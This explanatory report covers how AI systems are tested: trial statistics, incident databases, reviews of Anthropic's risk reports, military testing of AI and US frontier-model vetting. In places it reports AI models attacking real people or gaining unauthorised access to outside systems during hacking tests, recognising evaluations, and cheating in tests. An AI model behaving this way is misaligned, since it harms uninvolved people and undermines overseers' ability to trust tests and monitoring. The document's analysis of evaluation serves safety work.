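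Trials also miss rare harms. If a chatbot caused a severe crisis in one user out of 10,000, a trial with 3,160 users would have a 73% chance of including no cases. At the same rate, a service with 100 million users would cause 10,000 crises. Researchers could not ethically let a crisis develop to count it, so they would have to stop the trial for anyone who showed signs of serious harm.

### What incident databases can count

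The first evidence of rare harms often comes from incident databases, which collect reports of cases in which AI caused harm or nearly did. A single well-documented report can prove that a kind of failure is possible. In May 2025, as Velez and colleagues recall, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. The incident showed, without an experiment, that a chatbot could push a political claim on people who had not asked about it. Testers can turn such a case into a test for other models.

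Reports to an incident database can increase even when incidents do not. Suppose a database receives 50 reports one year and 100 the next. If people reported one in ten incidents in the first year and one in five in the second, there were 500 incidents in both years. If the share reported stayed the same but the number of users tripled, incidents doubled while the risk to each user fell by a third. To calculate a rate, analysts need to know how many people used the system and for how long, and usually only the company running it has those records.

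Comparing two incident databases can give a rough estimate of how many incidents are missing from both. If one lists 60 incidents, another lists 50, and 15 appear in both, the second contains a quarter of the incidents in the first. If it also contains a quarter of all incidents, there were about 200 in total. This method, which ecologists use to count animals, assumes that the databases were compiled independently. If both rely on the same newspapers, they will overlap more than independent databases would, and the estimate will be too low.

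Incident reports don't reveal harm that the victims can't see. Grok's remarks were easy to notice because they had nothing to do with the conversation. A user whose chatbot slipped a sentence about basic income into sensible advice on saving would see nothing to report, and a Spanish-speaking caller would not know that ambulances went to the right address more often for English speakers. Laws that require companies to report incidents can increase the number of reports, but mainly of events that somebody has recognised as incidents.

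### Should security institutes measure social harm?

Governments disagree about how much of this work belongs in a security institute. Britain ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech when it renamed its institute, and the White House told NIST in its July 2025 AI Action Plan to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its risk framework. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) places ARIA in the agency's Information Technology Laboratory, apart from the centre that runs the national security tests.

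Limiting a testing institute to security risks has practical advantages. Few people can test whether a model would help someone make biological weapons, and some of the work requires access to secrets, so an institute that also studies loneliness may do both jobs badly. The worst attacks could kill many people before anyone could intervene, while most social harms build up slowly enough for governments to respond. A narrow remit also keeps officials out of political arguments. If a government agency decides what counts as misinformation, its opponents will suspect it of judging their opinions. The definition may also change after each election, which would make results from different years impossible to compare.

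Supporters of a broader remit can reply that a hostile state could try to weaken a country without attacking a power station, by turning citizens against each other or destroying their trust in elections. The American plan partly reflects this view. It calls for NIST to test Chinese models for censorship and agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's views, and to consider turning its work on detecting deepfakes into a formal guideline. Washington therefore still treats slanted information as a security matter when it comes from a rival. But testing only foreign models would miss slanted information from an American company, or from an intruder who changed an American chatbot's instructions.

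The distinction is unclear in Britain too. Five of the eight researchers listed on the first version of the British persuasion study worked at the AI Security Institute, more than a year after it changed its name. The institute evidently still treated persuasion as a security issue, but not bias.

Leaving social harms to others is reasonable only if others can measure them. University researchers ran the covert persuasion trial with a private grant, but they had to build their own chatbot. They relied on Anthropic's figures for how often people discuss politics with a commercial one. Anthropic reported that elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in one week of September 2026. A government institute that already has agreements with the companies would be better placed to ask for such data and check it. Delay would also lose baseline data, because researchers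 cannot go back and measure how people behaved before chatbots became common.

The worry about political neutrality is serious, but it applies to some measurements more than others. Scoring a model for misinformation requires someone to decide what is true. The covert trial didn't require this, because the chatbot argued against whatever view each person already held and the researchers measured how much people changed their views. Measuring error rates by language doesn't require a political judgement either, although deciding what to do about them may.

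Politics can also narrow the agenda. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* describes a two-day exercise in October 2024, part of the ARIA programme, in which about 40 researchers found 139 new ways to break leading AI systems. NIST never published the results, reportedly because of political pressure. The findings concerned security weaknesses as well as social harm, so a security institute would have had good reason to want them.

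## How much does it show when a model passes?

Testers can prove that a danger exists by finding one clear example, but a clean result shows only that they did not find one in a particular search. Researchers in the unpublished 2024 exercise proved that leading AI systems had weaknesses by finding new ways to break them. If they had found none, the systems might have been sound, or two days might have been too short, or the researchers might have tried the wrong things.

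A calculation with invented numbers shows how unequal the two results are. Suppose experts think there is a 30% chance that a new model can help with a certain kind of attack. If the model lacks the ability, the test gives a false alarm 2% of the time, perhaps because of a grading mistake. If the model has the ability, the chance of a warning depends on how good the test is.

| Chance that the test detects a real danger | Chance of danger after a warning | Chance of danger after a pass |
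|---|---|---|
| 20% | 81% | 26% |
| 60% | 93% | 15% |
| 95% | 95% | 2% |

In the middle row, the chance that the model is dangerous and passes is 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, and the chance that it is harmless and passes is 0.7 × 0.98 = 0.686. The chance of danger after a pass is therefore

0.12 ÷ (0.12 + 0.686) ≈ 0.15.

If false alarms are rare, a warning from even a poor test is worth taking seriously. But a pass on the same test lowers the experts' estimate only from 30% to 26%, so an official who hears that a model passed needs to know how likely the test was to catch the problem.

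People can also disagree about what a warning sign means. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an incident from July 2026 in which Anthropic's Mythos 5, during one of AISI's hacking tests, attempted to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. When the researchers recreated the test in simulation, the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. A developer might dismiss the attack for that reason, but Mythos 5 also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model appears to think that nothing is real.

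### No failures in 300 trials

Suppose a model gets through 300 trials without a failure. The usual standard error does not work for a perfect score, so testers instead work out how high the failure rate could be before a clean run became implausible. If the model fails with probability p and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The testers set this equal to 5% and solve for p:

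(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n.

If a model passes all 300 trials in a test, the testers can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is no higher than about 1%. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of trials. At a million uses a day, a 1% failure rate would mean 10,000 failures a day.

The 1% is an upper limit, and the true rate may be far lower or even zero. A single failure in the 300 trials would raise the limit only to about 1.6%, but it would prove that the rate is above zero.

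Whether the ceiling on the failure rate is low enough depends on the harm. A company might accept 10,000 misspelt surnames a day, but not 10,000 sets of working instructions for a poison. Running ten times as many trials without a failure lowers the ceiling tenfold. Showing that a service with a million daily uses fails no more than once a day would therefore take three million trials without a failure.

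### When the trials are unlike real use

The rule of three works only if the trials are independent and drawn at random from real use, and the testers notice every failure. Tests of AI models often don't meet these conditions.

The most serious problem arises when a test leaves out a kind of use. Suppose 5% of real conversations last for hours, but the test includes only short ones. If the model fails in a tenth of the long conversations, that is 0.5% of all conversations, or 5,000 failures a day on a service with a million daily conversations. Even if the model passed three million tests with short conversations, they would not reveal these failures.

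Related trials count for less here too. If the 300 trials are ten versions of each of 30 questions, and the model always handles all ten the same way, the ceiling rises from 1% to about 10%. Weak grading also raises the ceiling, from 1% to 2% if the grader notices only half of all failures.

A low failure rate on ordinary requests is weak evidence that a model will withstand deliberate misuse. The rate measures how often people run into failures by chance, but an attacker looks for the rare request that causes a failure and can then repeat it or share it with others.

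Even a large sample can miss something. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes hacking tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, after a misconfiguration had connected the tests to the open internet. The company scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have had internet access, and reported three incidents on 30 July 2026. In August, while preparing transcripts to share with an outside evaluator, it found another set with internet access that its automated search had missed. This set contained a fourth incident, from January.

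Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. Finding those four is a useful check on the method, but four cases are too few to show that it rarely misses incidents. A search that caught only half of such incidents would have about a 6% chance of finding all four.

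### Other reasons a pass can mislead

Weak elicitation or a short test can make a capable model look harmless. If AISI had ended every run on the simulated network Zero Energy after a day, it would have recorded most of GPT-6 Astra's successes as failures. An outside tester that gets a model a few days before its release may not have time for long runs, so its report should state how long the runs lasted.

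A pass can also go out of date. It applies to one version of a model with particular tools, and a user may later connect the model to specialised software or train it further. AISI saw capability jump between two versions that were both called Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among the limitations of its own assessment that capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale". Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk of losing control of AI even a few months ahead.

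Finally, a model may behave differently because it recognises the test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how such recognition changes the model's behaviour.

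### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR, a US research organisation that evaluates frontier models, has repeatedly agreed with Anthropic that the company's models posed little risk, while finding fault with its evidence. METR's October 2026 review illustrates how a conclusion can be right even when the case for it is weak.

The review covered the misalignment section of the 186-page *Risk Report* that Anthropic published in August. A model is misaligned when it pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic argued that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, points out that the company's previous rating had been "very low".

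For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. They describe their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers state that they changed none of their conclusions during the company's checks.

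Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on the company's safeguards or on the training meant to make the models behave well. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. In the table's terms, they doubted that the test had a high chance of catching a real danger.

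Jurkovic and colleagues also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. These examples led them to think the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR's earlier reviews relied on similar reasoning. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) accepted that the risk from Claude Opus 4 was very low, partly because of the model's "limited capabilities". In March 2026, METR (2026) agreed with a similar claim about Claude Opus 4.6, though it considered several of the supporting arguments weak. It gave some weight to the model's weeks of public use without a major incident. That record comes from real use, but it has the same limits as the 300 trials, and it leaves out any failures that nobody noticed.

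In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. The argument drew on a survey of how people used the model. METR found the sample too small and the questions too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but agreed with it because of other evidence that the model couldn't do such research in key fields, including METR's own tests and the lack of public reports of the model doing so.

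Giving evaluators more access does not necessarily settle the matter. For two assessments published in November, METR saw a private version of the August report and much other confidential data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence could be interpreted in several ways.

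Readers have to trust METR's judgement on those points. Cotra objects to this kind of reliance because safety standards cannot develop if the evidence stays hidden. She also notes that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. A company that reports good scores on alignment benchmarks may simply have trained its models to do well on them.

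### Two arguments for safety

METR's reasoning depends on distinguishing two arguments that people often combine when they call a model safe. The first is that the model cannot cause the harm, and the second is that it could, but safeguards would prevent it.

In its report, Anthropic claims that its models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", meaning the ability to do serious things unnoticed. It also claims that measures such as monitoring would probably prevent a catastrophe, though it is less confident about some cases. It calls prevention only "somewhat likely" for harm from a hidden fault that affected a model's behaviour everywhere. Anthropic also argues that its models are unlikely to have such faults in the first place, but METR gave that argument little weight.

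A model's lack of a dangerous ability is a more robust argument for its safety than its safeguards are, as long as it still lacks that ability. If a model cannot plan a complex attack, it matters little whether a criminal gets past its filters or a spy steals a copy. The argument also holds for models that anyone can download, whose safeguards users can remove. The evidence comes from tests with the safeguards switched off.

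But this argument can quickly stop holding as models improve. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, while GPT-6 Astra solved it in every completed run. OpenAI could once have argued that its models were unable to carry out that kind of attack, but it now has to show that its safeguards would stop someone from using them to carry one out.

Safeguards need different evidence. Skilled people have to attack them in the form the public will use, and the company has to confirm that they keep working after release, because a filter can do well in laboratory tests and still leave a gap in daily use. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the commentary for security specialists, describes such a gap in one of Anthropic's classifiers, programs that screen for dangerous requests or answers. Anthropic had overlooked the gap for eleven months, and the discovery led the company to rate some chemical and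 biological risks as worse.

Arguing both that a model can't do serious harm and that safeguards would stop it can give more assurance than either argument alone, but less than multiplying their chances of failure suggests. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model can do some serious harm and a 20% chance that the safeguards would fail. If the two were independent, the chance of both would be 2%. But a model capable of the harm may also be harder to monitor. If the safeguards would fail 60% of the time with such a model, the chance of both is 6%.

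### Why imperfect tests are still useful

Despite these limitations, an imperfect test can still improve decisions about whether to release or use a model. Companies and governments have to make those decisions even when they don't have good tests.

If releasing a dangerous model would do 20 times as much damage as delaying any model for further checks, release is the better choice only when the chance of danger is below 1 in 20, or 5%. The model discussed earlier has a 30% chance of being dangerous, so without a test the developer should wait. If it passes the test that catches 95% of dangers, the chance falls to 2% and the developer can release it. If it passes the test that catches 60%, the chance is still 15%, so the developer should run a better test first.

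METR's May review, in which its own tests helped to tip the judgement, is a real example.

Testers can also measure how much their methods miss. The AI Security Institute did this with a program that looks for models cheating in tests. It ran the program on examples of cheating that people had identified by hand, to estimate how many the program overlooked, and told readers to treat the program's counts as lower bounds. Testers could do the same for other dangers by building a fault into a model and checking whether colleagues who don't know about it can find it.

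This defence of testing is weakest for rare catastrophes. Nobody can run enough realistic trials to show that a model will help cause a disaster less than once in a billion uses, and one mistaken release could be impossible to reverse. Evidence that the model lacks an ability needed to cause the disaster is more useful than a long series of trials without failures, but it must be updated often.

For more common and less severe failures, an organisation can start with limited use and collect better evidence as it goes. The city with the emergency-call summariser could have dispatchers listen to the calls behind the first 3,000 summaries and check each address. If they found no mistakes, the upper bound on the error rate in ordinary weeks would fall to about 0.1%, based on the city's own calls.

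## How do armed forces test the AI they use themselves?

Armed forces put new systems through test and evaluation (T&E) because an army may need its equipment most in a place where it has never used it, against an opponent trying to make it fail. A city, by contrast, can try out a call summariser in ordinary weeks and correct its mistakes before a flood. T&E begins before anyone builds the system and continues after soldiers start using it. An invented American example of such a system is a small reconnaissance drone with an image classifier that marks armoured vehicles on an analyst's screen.

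### From requirement to retest

The army first writes the requirements. Testers can check whether a drone "finds 95% of tanks within two kilometres in daylight", but "recognises tanks reliably" is too vague to test. The requirements should also name the terrain, the weather and the tricks an enemy might use, because the developer will choose training images to match. GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, has recommended that defence policy require programmes to involve testers in planning a purchase, test repeatedly as the design develops, and keep collecting feedback from users. The Pentagon accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one.

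The next stage is developmental testing, in which engineers look for faults while they can still change the design cheaply. They run the classifier on images that it did not see in training, then on images with fog, camouflage or a dirty lens. Finally, they fly the whole drone on a test range, because a classifier that does well on sharp photographs may fail on the compressed video that the drone's radio sends back.

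In operational testing, ordinary soldiers take the drone on a realistic mission while other soldiers play an enemy who hides vehicles, sets out decoys and jams the radio. A drone with a good classifier can still fail at this stage if the analyst cannot keep up with its alerts. For major programmes, an independent Pentagon office called the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) approves the test plan and judges the results. Realistic trials are expensive, so testers can rarely run many. If the drone finds 19 of the 20 tanks it flies past, its measured success rate is 95%, but the 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from about 75% to almost 100%.

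Once the drone is in use, its units send back data and the developer updates the classifier. An update can lower the average error rate and still make the system more dangerous. Suppose the old version mistook 5% of harmless objects for armoured vehicles, including 5% of buses. The new version mistakes only 4% of harmless objects overall, but 30% of buses. Testers who looked only at the average would approve the update, so testers need to rerun the old tests and compare the results for each type of object.

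### Where learning systems strain the process

The traditional process suits equipment whose design stays fixed and whose behaviour changes gradually. If a steel cable has held 100 kilograms and then 200, an engineer can be fairly sure that it will hold 150. Testers cannot make the same inference about a classifier, because it may give different answers to two pictures that look the same to a person. They also cannot try every picture, since a black-and-white image of only 20 by 20 pixels has 2⁴⁰⁰ possible versions, or roughly 1 followed by 120 zeros.

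The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* acknowledges that many AI components have become difficult to test comprehensively and that suitable methods and tools are still emerging. The department issued the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* in February 2025.

The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) concluded that the Department of the Air Force could not successfully incorporate AI at the time and would not be able to without much better testing. The National Academies described testing as "notoriously under-resourced" and called for far more funding, though they credited a Pentagon-wide group of AI testers with progress over the previous two years. Because the study describes the Air Force in 2023, it is not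 evidence of what the service can do now.

*Safe and Effective* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that the Pentagon as a whole needs rigorous ways to check that AI and autonomous systems follow good technical practice, comply with military policy and suit the way forces expect to fight. The drone could meet the first two conditions but fail the third if, for example, the army tested an analyst with one drone but planned to give each analyst ten.

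Generative AI makes it harder to decide what the tests should cover. The Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles for AI call for every AI capability to have "explicit, well-defined uses" and to be tested within those uses throughout its life. A classifier that identifies tanks meets this rule easily, but if officers use a language model to translate intercepted messages, summarise reports and draft orders, then to meet it, someone has to list those uses and test the model on each.

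The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, its name until November 2026) is partly responsible for making the principles testable and has also been developing guidance on generative AI. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that GAO found the office had filled only three of its ten responsible-AI posts by February 2026. In April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's responsible-AI plan were still incomplete. The department's Responsible AI Working Council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and officials cited the work on generative AI guidance as one reason.

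### Why most alerts can be false

Suppose the drone passes over 10,000 objects, of which 100 are armoured vehicles. The classifier is right 95% of the time about armoured vehicles and 95% of the time about everything else. It finds 95 of the vehicles and misses five. It also wrongly marks 5% of the other 9,900 objects, such as tractors and sheds, which produces 495 false alarms. The share of alerts that are correct is

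95 ÷ (95 + 495) ≈ 0.16, or 16%.

About five out of six alerts are therefore wrong, because harmless objects outnumber targets by 99 to 1. A laboratory test with equal numbers of tanks and tractors would hide the problem, since 95% of its alerts would be correct. Requiring a higher overall accuracy would not help either, because a classifier that never raised an alert would classify 99% of the objects correctly but find no tanks.

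Unfamiliar terrain raises the share of alerts that are false. Suppose the developer trained the classifier on desert images and the army sends the drone to a snowy forest, where the classifier correctly identifies 80% of armoured vehicles and 85% of other objects. It now finds 80 vehicles and raises 1,485 false alarms, so only 5% of its alerts are correct.

An analyst checks each alert before anyone acts on it, and how useful that check is depends on how much the analyst trusts the classifier. In the table, neither type of analyst rejects a real target, but a careful analyst catches 90% of the false alarms, while one who trusts the classifier too much catches 20%.

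| Terrain | Alerts | Correct alerts | False alarms approved by a careful analyst | False alarms approved by a trusting analyst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 590 | 95 | about 50 | 396 |
| Unfamiliar | 1,565 | 80 | about 149 | 1,188 |

The two problems also make each other worse. At 30 seconds an alert, the analyst needs about five hours to review the alerts from the familiar terrain and 13 for those from the unfamiliar terrain. A careful analyst who falls behind will probably start approving alerts after a glance. Others may instead ignore a classifier that is usually wrong, and miss real tanks. Testers can learn which happens only by testing the classifier and the analyst together, with a realistic number of targets and a realistic workload.

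The developer could require a higher confidence score before the classifier raises an alert. If the false-alarm rate fell to 1% and the drone still found 95 vehicles, almost half the alerts would be correct. But the classifier would usually miss more targets at a stricter setting, so the army has to decide whether false alarms or missed targets do more harm.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, does not apply to the drone while it is unarmed. If the army adds a warhead, the rules depend on whether an operator or the drone selects the target. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the latest public text of the directive, defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, under its definition, is one that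 chooses and attacks targets by itself after someone has switched it on.

The same hardware can fall into either category. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone that the American company Anduril markets as able to carry out a whole mission under human supervision. But the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still decides whether to attack each target, so in practice the Altius works as a semi-autonomous weapon.

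Both kinds of weapon must leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" in decisions about force, but a person does not have to approve every shot. In *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". That claim goes further than the directive's text, which provides a way to approve weapons that choose their own targets. The phrase "appropriate levels" has no formal definition, and Just Security reports that American diplomats said in 2016 that the right level depends on the circumstances. Since there is no fixed number to check against, testers have to find out whether operators understand what the weapon will do, can see its status and can switch it off in time.

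The testing rules are more specific, and they apply however the Pentagon buys the weapon:

- Testers must use realistic conditions, including an enemy who adapts, and look for behaviour that nobody anticipated.
- The weapon must finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask the operator.
- Its developers must show that they can reprogram it quickly.
- After the first operational tests, they must check that later changes have not weakened critical safety features. Some changes may require a new operational test of the whole system.

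Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before the forces can use them. The main exemptions cover weapons that defend bases, ships, vehicles or drones by attacking objects such as incoming missiles while an operator supervises. A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. Moving an armed version of the drone from desert to forest could require a new review. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need, but the directive's testing rules still apply.

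Little information about the review is public. In 2019, the Pentagon said that no weapon had yet needed to go through it, according to a 2023 Breaking Defense report. The directive had been in force since 2012.

In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by 3 September and review it every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive previously had no fixed revision cycle. By early December the Pentagon did not appear to have published a new version.

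A revision has many questions to settle. Just Security describes a commander who sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for the tanks one by one and still count as semi-autonomous. Until the Pentagon decides, testers cannot tell whether a hit on one of those tanks is a success or an unauthorised attack.

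A harder problem is software that helps choose targets but is not part of a weapon. The unarmed drone is exempt from the directive even if artillery fires at whatever its classifier marks. CSIS proposes treating the software that links the steps from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system in its own right. This would bring the classifier under the rules, but also a lot of ordinary military software unless the Pentagon defined the category narrowly.

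### The 2026 memorandum

The order to update the directive is part of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which sets policy for AI across the armed forces and intelligence agencies. It aims to speed up the adoption of AI, adapt commercial and open-source systems, make sure they work, and keep commanders accountable for their use. It replaced a Biden administration memorandum.

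The document distinguishes reliability from robustness, which people often confuse. Reliability means performing as required, without failure, "under given conditions". Robustness means maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, including some the system's makers did not intend. The drone's results in the desert are evidence of its reliability, but an army also needs its results in the snowy forest to judge its robustness.

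The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no supplier can disable or materially change an AI system that American forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The stated purpose is to protect troops, but the rule would also help testers, because an update they didn't know about could invalidate their results.

Trump's memorandum on national security AI gave officials until 3 October 2026 to submit standard methods for testing that AI and to change their purchasing rules so that they could bring in the most advanced models quickly. Agencies therefore had to prepare to buy faster before they had any experience with the new test methods. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* warns that such a standard is only as good as the means of verifying it. The memorandum also calls for plans for an AI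 test range, if money is available.

### Fewer independent testers

A year before the memorandum, the Pentagon had sharply reduced its independent test office. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to go from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30 and to end its contractor support within seven days. He expected to save $300 million a year. Scanlon (2026), in *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, summarises what GAO found when it audited the results:

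| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian posts at DOT&E | 126 | 45 (September 2025) |
| Programmes under its oversight | 265 (fiscal 2024) | 173 (fiscal 2025) |

The number of programmes for each civilian post rose from about two to almost four. Staff told GAO that the additional programmes were often outside their own field and that the office was short of expertise in electronic warfare. That shortage matters for drones, which an enemy will try to jam. One of the two directorates the office closed had handled emerging technologies.

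The cuts only partly explain why the list is shorter. Some programmes had finished testing, others had merged or ended, and the office decided that some no longer needed oversight. GAO warned that weapons could reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls", but Scanlon notes that it identified no case of this happening. Because fewer people are now looking, the absence of known cases is less reassuring than it would have been in 2024.

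In February 2026 DOT&E oversaw only 15 of the roughly 110 projects in the middle tier of acquisition, a faster purchasing route that skips some of the usual steps. Staff feared that the armed services could use this route to avoid tests that the law requires. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) raises the question of whether Congress should explicitly require oversight of such projects. Some members of Congress called the cuts "costly and reckless" in a letter to Hegseth, which the Office of Senator Warren (2026) published in August.

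### Speed against testing

One argument for faster adoption is that during another year of trials, soldiers keep using older methods that also make mistakes. If analysts without the drone find only 60 of 100 armoured vehicles, a drone that finds 95 may be worth having despite its false alarms. Early use also provides data from real missions, which can improve the system sooner than another season on a test range.

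Hegseth openly accepted the trade-off in November 2025, saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." The Pentagon has continued to move quickly since. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the memo came exactly two months after Hegseth proposed the new command.

Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the Pentagon's first AI chief, made the opposing case when CNAS launched its report. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* quotes his warning that if the military fields systems as fast as possible for fear of losing to China, their faults will appear on the battlefield, where "the adversary always gets a vote". An enemy who finds a rare weakness can exploit it on every flight. The National Security Commission on AI warned in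 2021 that poor testing could also slow adoption.

How much testing a system needs depends on what a mistake would do and whether anyone could correct it. An analyst can discard a false alarm from an unarmed drone, so the army could reasonably give an early version of the drone to a few units and improve it while they use it. A munition that selects its own targets needs much stronger test evidence before its first mission, because it may kill someone before anyone notices a mistake.

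Even for the unarmed drone, early use can replace some testing only if someone records what happens and has the authority to withdraw the system. If units reported what each marked object turned out to be, the army could learn within days that 95% of the alerts in the forest were false. Testers are needed to collect and check these reports, so cutting their number weakens one of the best arguments for moving faster.

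## How does the US government test frontier models?

A company normally needs no one's permission to sell a frontier model to the public, so the US government lacks the simple control an army has when it can refuse to buy a drone that fails its tests. Federal testers therefore depend on companies for early access to new models. But in June 2026 the government forced one company to withdraw two models, and other companies now have to consider what would happen if they refused a government request.

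### The centre at NIST

The main civilian tester is the centre at NIST, called CAISI until autumn 2026 and CAISSI since. It gets models through voluntary agreements, and OpenAI and Anthropic made the first two in 2024. The Congressional Research Service notes that those two agreements gave NIST access to major new models before and after their release, but did not provide for public reporting of the tests.

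In May 2026, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that the government had also renegotiated the two older agreements to fit the Trump administration's plans for AI. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reports that, under the May agreements, CAISI studies versions of the companies' models with reduced or no safeguards. Testing can also take place in classified environments. There, testers could presumably ask questions that would be unsafe to type into a company's own system, such as questions about real weapons or real weaknesses in government networks.

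The centre draws on other agencies' expertise through Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), a taskforce it has chaired since November 2024. NIST lists the first members as the Pentagon, including the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence; the departments of Energy and Homeland Security; ten Energy Department laboratories; and the National Institutes of Health. Members lend specialists and equipment, develop tests and run joint red-teaming exercises. For example, a weapons laboratory can judge whether a model's advice on handling nuclear material would work. By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part.

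CAISI has strong technical staff but little money, and it cannot make anyone act on its findings. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million. Britain's AISI has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with their June models list several weaknesses that AISI found and none that CAISI found, though CAISI may have found as many and reported them privately. CAISI is also vulnerable to political pressure. In April the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days, partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic, where he used to work. Chris Fall replaced him.

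The Wall Street Journal reported on 9 June, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out a new executive order. Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, names the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, as one of those officials. CAISI was to keep testing models for the government's own use. A White House spokeswoman did not deny the report and said only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda. Senator Budd's office (2026) released a letter in which the Republican senator asked Cairncross and the president's science adviser to let CAISI publish as much as possible.

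The pause either had exceptions or did not last. NIST lists a CAISI assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released a week after the newspaper's report. The centre has also kept publishing on methods, including its November draft on measuring uplift. But these documents do not include the results of the government's own pre-release tests of the newest American models.

### Executive Order 14409, step by step

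President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. He had postponed an earlier ceremony because he worried that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). The order divided responsibility for testing among several security agencies rather than giving CAISI the central role. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* mentions reports that some officials had pushed for this arrangement.

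Suppose a company plans to give a new model to a group of banks and power companies on 1 September and to the public on 1 October. Section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), describes what the company and the government can do before then.

The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, must first develop a classified benchmark of what models can do in cyberattacks. They must consult NIST, among others, but the order does not require them to use CAISI's tests. The benchmark measures only cyber capability. A model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a pathogen would not count as covered, although CAISI could still examine it under its own agreements.

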